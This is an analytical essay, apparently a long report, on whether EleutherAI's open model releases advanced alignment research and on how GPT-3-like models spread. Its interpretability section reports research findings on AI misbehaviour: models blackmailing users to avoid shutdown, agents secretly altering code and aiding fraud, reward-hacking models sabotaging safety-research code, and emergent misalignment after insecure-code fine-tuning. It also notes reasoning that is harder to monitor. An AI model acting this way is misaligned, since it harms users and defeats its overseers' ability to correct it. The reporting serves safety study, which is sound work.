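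Black and colleagues also suggested having a model write out its reasoning for people to read. GPT-NeoX-20B was probably too small for this to be much use. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that written reasoning improved answers only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering, and they now monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

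The GPT-NeoX-20B paper warns that a model's written monologue could stop reflecting how it makes decisions. Newer models show signs of a related problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

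The fourth direction was to use a language model to simulate an agent, for example by giving it a story about a character with a goal. Black and colleagues wanted to know whether such agents would be less inclined to seek power or to game their measure of success. A chatbot's personality is a simulated character of a sort, and on its *Alignment* page Anthropic describes work on "the ideal persona" for Claude. The results so far are discouraging. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described AI agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The scenarios were all invented, and modern assistants have had a great deal of training beyond predicting text, so these experiments don't quite answer the original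 question.

The fifth direction was to use language models as tools for alignment research, to suggest ideas, help with writing or draft whole papers for people to review. No model that EleutherAI released was good enough for this, but the companies' own models now are, at least for some of the work. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

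Black and colleagues warned that this direction might also speed up AI development in general. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin criticised the company over this figure, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it ordinary business. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though catastrophic risk was still low.

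### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were used on very small models before they were applied to some of the strongest models of their day. Interpretability researchers found early on that a single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and legal citations. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to recover those directions from the model's activations.

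It takes a list of activations, x, and processes it in two steps:

`f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b)`

`x̂ = W_dec × f`

The first step turns x into a much longer list, f, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Each entry is the strength of one "feature". The second step tries to rebuild x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset b to make this loss as small as possible:

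`loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|`

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. This term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder has three features: "dogs" with direction (1, 0), "French" with (0, 1) and "contracts" with (0.6, 0.8). Using "dogs" at strength 3 and "French" at strength 4 rebuilds the activations perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Using "contracts" alone at strength 5 also rebuilds them perfectly, with a loss of only 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the simpler explanation, that the text is about contracts. The autoencoder also tends to understate how strong a feature is, because reducing the strength to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.0025 + 0.495 = 0.4975.

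Researchers at Conjecture, the company that Leahy and Black founded, described an early version of the method in late 2022. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) then applied it to Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To judge the features without relying on their own impressions, they had one language model describe what a feature responded to, and another use that description to predict the feature's strength on other text. Their features scored better than single neurons and directions found by standard statistical methods. They could also change one of the model's answers by altering fewer features than an older method required.

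About three weeks later, in October 2023, Anthropic published a study that applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer it had trained on the Pile. The two teams worked in parallel, so Anthropic would almost certainly have developed the method without Pythia, though EleutherAI's dataset was useful to both.

Scaling up autoencoders was expensive, and the companies did it internally. Anthropic (2024) first used a four-layer model to study how much additional computing power improves the results. In May 2024 its researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average word fragment. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described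 itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

Within nine months, a method that outsiders had tried on a 70-million-parameter model was in use on leading commercial models. It was much less clear that the method made anyone safer. When OpenAI's team replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed information important to its predictions.

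Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to use sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model. Simple probes on the raw activations did better, especially on kinds of request the probes had not been trained on. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the team's wider move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks.

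Anthropic's researchers still use sparse autoencoders but expect less of them. *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still called them "a valuable tool". In December, however, Lindsey wrote that the team now focused mainly on uses within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in its written reasoning. Its long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts was no longer the main focus.

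The evidence from Gemma 2 also matters for premise 3. It came from a model with 9 billion parameters that anyone could download, and it pointed to a weakness that mattered to people working on much stronger systems. Researchers can learn from a small model that a method is unreliable and avoid depending on it later.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity or praised leading Nazis, though neither subject appeared in the training examples. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

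To measure misalignment, the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the original model. On a broader set of questions, its rate was 6 per cent.

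Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment, which seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

Other researchers soon looked for the same effect in open-weight models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
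|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Insecure code | About 6%, and only 67% of all answers were coherent |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | Up to 40%, with 99% coherent |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | The same kind of bad advice | About 8% |

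The last two rows come from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who replaced the code with bad advice because it gave a cleaner effect. Betley and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they could show that it had changed but not how. Soligo, Turner and colleagues could examine the internals of an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They compared its activations for misaligned and aligned answers and found a single direction that separated them. Removing that direction greatly reduced the misalignment, even in copies of the model trained on a different set of bad advice.

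In the same month, June 2025, OpenAI's researchers published their own study of GPT-4o. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The two teams used different tools on models from different companies and reached much the same explanation, that fine-tuning had strengthened a general tendency already in the model. This is probably the best evidence for premise 3 since EleutherAI proposed it.

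But Betley and colleagues made the discovery in a strong private model and then found it in weaker open ones, the reverse of the order EleutherAI had in mind. If they had begun with the open Qwen coding model, they would have seen the effect at a rate of about 6 per cent in a model that was often incoherent, and they might well have ignored it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, showed almost no effect. The open models that mattered were Alibaba's, which had already been trained as chat assistants. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B would have been poor substitutes because they lacked that training.

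Anthropic's researchers later found a similar pattern in conditions close to those of commercial training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of their tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, much as the request for a security class had done with GPT-4o. Anthropic said it had begun using this method in training Claude. The method comes closer than anything else discussed here to the standard in the forum comment, but it has worked on current systems, not superhuman ones, and its development relied little on EleutherAI's models.

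### Reasons to doubt that results carry over

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper itself contains good evidence against premise 3. Black and colleagues asked several models to add two-digit numbers, without giving them any worked examples:

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 0.6 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 2.5 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 175 billion | 76.9 |
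| FairSeq | 13 billion | 2.0 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 23.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 57.0 |

The GPT-3 sizes are estimates that OpenAI had not confirmed. Someone who could study only the three smaller GPT-3 models would have found almost no arithmetic ability to investigate and could easily have concluded that such models can't add. A dangerous ability could be missing from small models in the same way, and researchers then couldn't find the mechanism behind it by studying those models.

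Training matters as well as size. GPT-J did far better than a FairSeq model with twice as many parameters, perhaps because the Pile contains a lot of mathematics. The wording of the questions matters too, since Razeghi and colleagues measured only 1.6 per cent for GPT-J on a similar task. Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models improved substantially on a broad test of knowledge when given five worked examples. Earlier researchers had reported that such examples don't help models on this test, but they had studied only GPT-3. Black and colleagues took the discrepancy as a warning against drawing strong conclusions from a single model.

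The difference in training has grown since then. EleutherAI trained GPT-J only to predict text. Companies now train their strongest models to act as assistants and agents, with rewards for completing long tasks, and this may teach them to cheat or hide things in ways that GPT-J's training did not. Outsiders could try to imitate the training on a small model, but companies keep the details secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether their model resembles the systems they are worried about.

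Defenders of premise 3 can point out that a method may be worth trying on one model even if it was developed on a very different one. A company that reads about a promising technique for Pythia can test it on its own systems quite cheaply. Direct preference optimisation spread this way, without anyone first having to assume that GPT-J resembled Llama 3.1 405B. Results from several unrelated families of models are also more convincing than results from one. Emergent misalignment would be less worrying if it had occurred only in GPT-4o, because it might then have been a quirk of OpenAI's training.

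The companies also have to extrapolate. Nobody can study a superhuman system before one exists, so anyone preparing for one has to study something weaker. Companies usually extrapolate less far than outsiders, from one of their own models to the next. Open-weight models have become much stronger, which reduces how far outsiders have to extrapolate. This helps the general case for open research, but it does less for EleutherAI's three model families, which soon fell far behind the strongest models.

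The objections are strongest against claims that something is absent or rare. A small model that never deceives anyone is poor evidence that a large one won't. When researchers fine-tuned models on the same kind of insecure code, the rate of emergent misalignment ranged from almost zero in GPT-4o mini to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. Methods and warnings have carried over better, because developers can check them on the stronger model.

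### What safety claims about the strongest models rest on

By 2026 companies were publishing detailed arguments that their strongest models were safe enough to use. These arguments show how much current methods can support. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering several models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one. Anthropic judged that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was "very unlikely", partly because it had not encountered such a problem in its earlier models. This is the same kind of inference as premise 3, but across a much smaller gap between models. Anthropic still listed as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

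*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review that METR carried out in October. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

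In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's rating for misalignment has since risen from "very low" to "low".

If METR is right, no alignment research had yet produced a method that could establish the safety of a frontier model, let alone a superhuman one. Anthropic's methods fell short even though it had full access to its own models' weights, training data and checkpoints. EleutherAI's releases let outsiders help develop such methods, but lack of access was not the only obstacle. The risk was low in July 2026 mostly because of what the models could not yet do, and that protection weakens as companies train more capable ones.

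## Whether the spread of the technology was inevitable

Premise 4 holds that the ability to build models like GPT-3 would reach dangerous actors whatever EleutherAI did. People often shorten this to "the spread was inevitable", which runs together three claims:

1. Well-funded organisations would soon build such models.
2. Almost anyone could build one.
3. Releasing or withholding a model would make no difference to when other people got one.

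The claim about timing matters most to a group deciding whether to publish a model, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. Even if every large technology company can build its own GPT-3, a fraudster with a laptop can't, so a public release may give fraudsters a model years sooner than they would otherwise get one.

### The claims in the 2021 post

EleutherAI wrote that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release happened "the moment the paper was published". Nobody has measured that damage, so the figure itself can't be tested, though the reasoning behind it can. If the paper contained nearly everything people needed to know, OpenAI gained almost nothing by withholding the weights, the training code and the data.

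The post also credits OpenAI with an estimate of "at best a ~6 month lead time over replications". The figure probably comes from an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 attended by researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports a suggestion made there that developers might have a "six- to nine-month advantage" before others could reproduce their results.

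If that is the source, EleutherAI turned the bottom of a range into an upper limit and a workshop remark into an estimate by OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* notes that the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The speaker may have worked at OpenAI, as Brundage did, or may not have.

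### How fast well-funded developers caught up

Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours in 2022 investigating how models like GPT-3 had spread. He studied nine models in detail, consulted about 30 experts, and published the results through Rethink Priorities as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it met two conditions. It had to be a dense network, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every word, trained to predict the next word. And its training had to take at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

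`operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text`

Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations. A model could therefore qualify with a third of GPT-3's training compute, and GPT-NeoX-20B fell just short of that level.

| Event | Date | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 months |
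| Naver, a South Korean internet company, announces HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 19 months |
| Google publishes its paper on PaLM, a much better model | April 2022 | 22 months |
| Meta offers researchers the weights of OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months |
| BigScience, an international research project, lets anyone download BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 months |

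Gopher fits the six-month figure well. EleutherAI couldn't have known this in June 2021, because DeepMind kept the model secret for a year. DeepMind also had a head start, because it began scaling up its language models before OpenAI published GPT-3. Google had the money and engineers to follow just as fast, but Cottier thought it had paid less attention to scaling. He estimated that Google took 18 months to build a better model.

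The six systems that EleutherAI listed as evidence were a weaker guide to what rivals could do:

| System | Developer | Comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | Older, with about 8 billion parameters |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | Older, with 17 billion parameters |
| Switch Transformer | Google | Uses only part of its network for each word |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | More parameters, but about a sixth of the training |
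| HyperCLOVA | Naver | Plausibly as capable, in Korean |
| Wudao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Uses only part of its network for each word |

Of EleutherAI's six examples, Cottier counted only HyperCLOVA as GPT-3-like, and he gave it a 50 per cent chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3. Parameter counts made some of the others look stronger than they were. Switch Transformer, whose weights Google had published, uses only some of its parameters for each input, and in 2022 Black and colleagues wrote that no public model of this kind performed as well as a dense model with 10 billion parameters. EleutherAI was right that well-funded developers would catch up, but most of its examples weren't evidence that they already had.

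Companies in several countries became able to build models on the scale of GPT-3, but they mostly kept the weights to themselves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a rapid succession of announcements after GPT-3 of dense models with 100 to 530 billion parameters. It also notes that the largest freely available models were a tenth to a hundredth the size of industry's largest.

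The weakest of Cottier's main figures is the 23 months it took for an openly available model to match GPT-3. He counted OPT-175B as a match because its average score on 14 tests was about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's, a gap that only just met a threshold he called somewhat arbitrary. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers who applied. After a reader objected that people who used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3, Cottier replied that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication.

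The wait was longer if the model had to be uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could simply download such a model in mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and reported that its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. LLaMA too was meant for approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had put the weights online for everyone.

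### Who could afford to build one

EleutherAI cited its own volunteers as proof that "just about anyone" could build a model like GPT-3, but those volunteers never built one. They needed a company's graphics chips even to build the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B.

Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, gives a much shorter list of builders. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model built in the two years after GPT-3 came from a company with more than $10 million and a serious interest in machine learning, working either alone or with a university or a state body. He found none that academics, volunteers, very small companies or state laboratories had built alone.

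Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by skilled engineers:

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier was 90 per cent confident in the ranges given in brackets. Money and skill could partly replace each other. He thought that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because almost everything had to work the first time. A team with $10 million could make more mistakes and still succeed, and might need only about four people with two years' experience of training large models.

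Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the skills to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was overconfident because a larger model would have brought problems the team had never faced, but he still put the chance above 20 per cent. By either estimate, EleutherAI's experience shows that a few talented volunteers might replicate GPT-3 if a company gave them millions of dollars' worth of computing, which is a much narrower group than "just about anyone".

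The claim became truer with time. Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. In March 2022 DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with only 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's prediction error if trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training it would take 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 took. He concluded that a group like EleutherAI could probably train such a model by late 2022.

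Using a model was always far cheaper than building one. Cottier estimated that someone with the weights of BLOOM could produce 150 million words in a day for $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run such a model themselves. The gap between the cost of building a model and the cost of running one is the main weakness in the argument that publishing the paper did nearly all the damage. Only people with millions of dollars could use the paper to build a model, while published weights spared everyone else that expense.

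### Whether secrecy slowed anyone down

Cottier's findings on what sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models are more favourable to EleutherAI. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 first, above donated computing power and open-source software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the data, chips and engineers, but he thinks they were held back because they didn't know how useful such models were or how reliably they improved with size. EleutherAI had said much the same in 2021, writing that "the only secret was that it was possible".

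But the paper probably didn't cause most of the publicity. OpenAI deliberately made it dull and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. For about six weeks afterwards, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code on Twitter. Specialists at rival companies would have read the paper anyway, and Cottier couldn't separate its effect on them from that of the publicity or inside knowledge. Still, some of the damage that EleutherAI attributed to the paper more likely came from the API.

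Developers probably also slowed the spread by publishing late. Cottier's best guess was that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published the paper four months earlier than it did. He estimated that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays probably slowed the spread significantly, but didn't estimate by how much. A member of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that the company had delayed its paper partly because of worries about advanced AI, "but it's months, it doesn't really count".

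Not publishing the research would also have delayed other developers by months. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, someone else would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

EleutherAI's project shows how OpenAI's secrecy affected a group without much money. The volunteers based their training settings on those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, which Cottier thought saved them about a month. But he thought the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months, and the lack of a large enough public dataset by about four weeks. If the GPT-3 paper had given away 99 per cent of what mattered, the missing pieces should have delayed the volunteers less.

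The contrast with GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within months, while GPT-3 took far longer. Cottier gave two reasons for the difference. GPT-3 needed about a hundred times as much computing power, which was lucky for anyone hoping to slow its spread. OpenAI also chose not to release any version of GPT-3, although it had released smaller versions of GPT-2.

The post calls it "futile" to try to keep the technology from bad actors. Keeping it from them forever may be futile, but withholding a model can still delay access. The decisions of OpenAI and DeepMind to withhold models probably delayed it by months, and perhaps by years for people who couldn't train their own. How useful a few months' delay is depends on what people do with the time.

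These estimates are all rough. Cottier warned that many of his main conclusions were "not supported by much hard evidence" and that his figures could often be wrong by a factor of ten. The dates of the models are much more certain than his estimates of what would have happened had people acted differently. He was also more sympathetic to secrecy than EleutherAI, and recommended that developers stop publishing large new datasets.

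### How far ahead each release was

To measure how much EleutherAI's own releases changed, one would want to know their counterfactual lead:

`lead = date of a comparable public model without the release − date of the release`

Nobody can observe the first of these dates. The nearest substitute is the date when another developer actually published a comparable model.

| EleutherAI's model | Released | Next comparable model | Interval |
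|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | March 2021 | Meta's FairSeq, 2.7 billion, December 2021 | 9 months |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | June 2021 | Meta's FairSeq, 6.7 billion, December 2021 | 6 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | Meta's OPT, 30 billion, May 2022 | 3 months |

By this measure, EleutherAI brought the dates forward only by months, and a lead that short limits both the harm and the benefit of a release.

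The result depends heavily on which models count as comparable. GPT-NeoX-20B was only modestly larger than the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model that Meta had already published. Black and colleagues compared the two in 32 evaluations. GPT-NeoX-20B did better in 22 and worse in four, and the other six showed no clear difference. Someone who only needed a large English model might say that EleutherAI's last release had almost no lead.

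The lead was much longer for researchers who needed the training text, such as those studying memorisation. OPT did not come with its complete training dataset, and neither did BLOOM, which appeared 13 months after GPT-J. The lead also depends on language. Black and colleagues list a public version of PanGu-α with 13 billion parameters, twice the size of GPT-J, but it was a Chinese-language model.

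Even with a perfect match, the interval would only be an estimate, because EleutherAI may have influenced its successors. If its work helped Meta finish OPT sooner, the true lead was longer than three months. For example, if the Pile saved Meta one month, then without EleutherAI, OPT would have appeared in June 2022, giving GPT-NeoX-20B a four-month lead. The true lead was shorter if Meta would have published sooner without a rival that already met the demand.

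EleutherAI certainly had some influence on other groups' work. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's team trained the model partly on sections of the Pile, including its patents, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Cottier thought using the Pile might have saved the team more than a week. But the team found it "particularly full of duplicate documents" and left out sections that seemed to make training unstable. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, Biderman and another member also became heavily involved in BigScience.

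All three successors in the table came from Meta, and several researchers worked on both FairSeq and OPT. The short intervals therefore depend on one company's decisions. If Meta had kept its models private, the next general-purpose model of this kind might well have been BLOOM, in July 2022. (Salesforce published a family of models for writing code that spring, but it had trained them partly on the Pile.) GPT-J's lead would then have been 13 months instead of six, and GPT-NeoX-20B's would have been five instead of three.

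### Why Meta and BigScience released their models

Meta's stated reasons for releasing OPT were close to EleutherAI's. Zhang and colleagues wrote that restricted access to large models had limited research into how the models work and held back progress on problems such as bias and toxic language. They wanted more people to have a say in what counts as a risk or a harm, and thought this was possible only if the models were available for study. They named EleutherAI as one of a few exceptions to the secrecy around large models, but didn't say that its example had persuaded them.

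Meta's researchers also argued that sharing OPT-175B would reduce carbon emissions by saving others from repeating the work. They put the emissions from developing it at 75 tons, compared with an estimated 500 tons for GPT-3. They also published a training logbook, which records at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months, on a cluster of 992 graphics chips. This record suggests that a model like GPT-3 was not simple to copy.

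Meta didn't treat the spread of its largest model, OPT-175B, as inevitable. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but the company limited OPT-175B to researchers who applied, and barred commercial use. The team considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted people to study its limitations first. They had reason to be cautious, because OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did.

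BigScience went further and let anyone download BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. In its announcement, it said that universities, non-profits and smaller companies found it hard to create, study or even use large models, and that it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo". The AI company Hugging Face organised the project, and French research agencies supplied about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer.

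Meta and BigScience were both reacting to companies that kept models such as GPT-3 private. This gives EleutherAI's argument some support, because it suggests that both would have released large models even if EleutherAI had never existed. But Meta's project depended on the company's wealth and BigScience's on a government's supercomputer, and neither Meta nor the government was obliged to provide these resources.

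### Open models since LLaMA

Open-weight models became much stronger after 2022. Meta followed LLaMA with Llama 2 in July 2023, and this time allowed most companies to use it commercially. In China, Alibaba published a long series of Qwen models. In January 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, published R1, which came close in mathematics and programming to o1, a model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier.

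Cottier later joined Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In November 2024 he and his colleagues there found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the test. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on an index that combines many tests. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind the best models the public could use.

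Such measurements start from the day a company releases its model. Companies may finish a model long before that, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so their real lead over open developers can be longer. A small gap in test scores also doesn't mean that all developers have the same knowledge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more computing power. But it finds that developers also have private methods for using that power more efficiently, and concludes that the technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. The analysis leaves out newer models that reason at length before answering, so it may not apply to the strongest models.

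Most of Cottier's forecasts from 2022 have held up. He was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers would publish less, and in March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 without disclosing its size. He gave a 65 per cent chance that Google would publish fewer of its best models. Google has kept its strongest Gemini models private and released the weights of a weaker family, Gemma. He also gave a 70 per cent chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and deliberately spread its own models. That has been true so far, with a year left.

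He was less successful at predicting how many organisations would build GPT-3-like models. He guessed about 20 more by August 2024, but by April of that year Epoch AI had already counted 81 models above the same threshold of computing power. That count includes several models from some developers, and some that don't produce text, but his guess was probably still too low. EleutherAI was closer to the truth about the spread of the ability to build a model as good as GPT-3.

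The publication of the strongest open models is harder to call inevitable, because so few organisations can afford to train them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued, much as EleutherAI had, that a lead protected by secrecy is only temporary. But DeepSeek could have believed that and still sold access to R1 without publishing it. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models unpublished and sold access to them, while releasing others. Meta, which had done more than any other Western company to make strong models public, became more hesitant. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

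Even developers who publish their models' weights often keep their training methods secret. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open projects, reports that many organisations do this for competitive reasons. It also describes developers who work together to reproduce existing models because the original licences are too restrictive. As long as such groups can get enough computing power, a company that withholds a model can expect somebody to try to copy it.

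Governments influence how much computing power these groups can find. France provided it for BLOOM, and a state-backed Chinese laboratory helped to train PanGu-α. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes it harder for Chinese companies, the main publishers of open models, to keep up. A government could also forbid companies under its jurisdiction from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability. The best public model would then depend on what companies elsewhere chose to publish.

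Calling a release inevitable is also somewhat circular when only a few organisations are able and willing to make it. Each can say that another will publish if it doesn't, but this is true only because one of them eventually publishes. EleutherAI was one of these few organisations when it released GPT-J in June 2021. Other companies could already build a similar model, but no one else published a comparable one in English for the next six months.

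## Who gained from the releases: researchers, AI companies and attackers

EleutherAI's releases gave people models they would otherwise have waited months for, and premise 5 is about who those people were. Black and colleagues expected GPT-NeoX-20B to "benefit primarily people who have less funding and infrastructure". They thought the leading labs would gain little because those labs already had better models and knew that scaling up works. Knowing that scaling up works mattered much more than knowing the details of how to build a model, since many teams had worked out those details for themselves within two years.

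Black and colleagues added that the leading labs have far fewer people working on ethics and alignment than on making models more capable. If outside researchers are more likely than lab staff to work on safety, giving them a model shifts the balance of research towards safety.

A group gains from a release if it can do things with the model that it couldn't have done otherwise. OpenAI already had GPT-3, so it gained almost nothing from GPT-NeoX-20B, while a doctoral student with one good workstation gained a lot. A fraudster with the same equipment would also gain. This reasoning distinguishes people by how much money they have, not by what they intend, so to show that a release helps researchers more than attackers, EleutherAI also needed an argument about how much damage poorly funded attackers can do.

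### What leading companies got from the weights

A company with a stronger model had little direct use for the weights. When CoreWeave announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it published results from a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 28.8 per cent and GPT-J 27.4 per cent. CoreWeave presented this as a significant lead over comparable models, but its comparison included only two GPT-3 models, both among the smaller ones.

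Companies gained more from what other people did with the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with direct preference optimisation, a method its inventors had tested on GPT-J. Such methods are worth money because they make a chatbot more useful to customers as well as better behaved. Neither reason in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper covers this gain. EleutherAI could hardly object, though, since it wanted companies to adopt outsiders' alignment research.

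### What builders got from the Pile and the code

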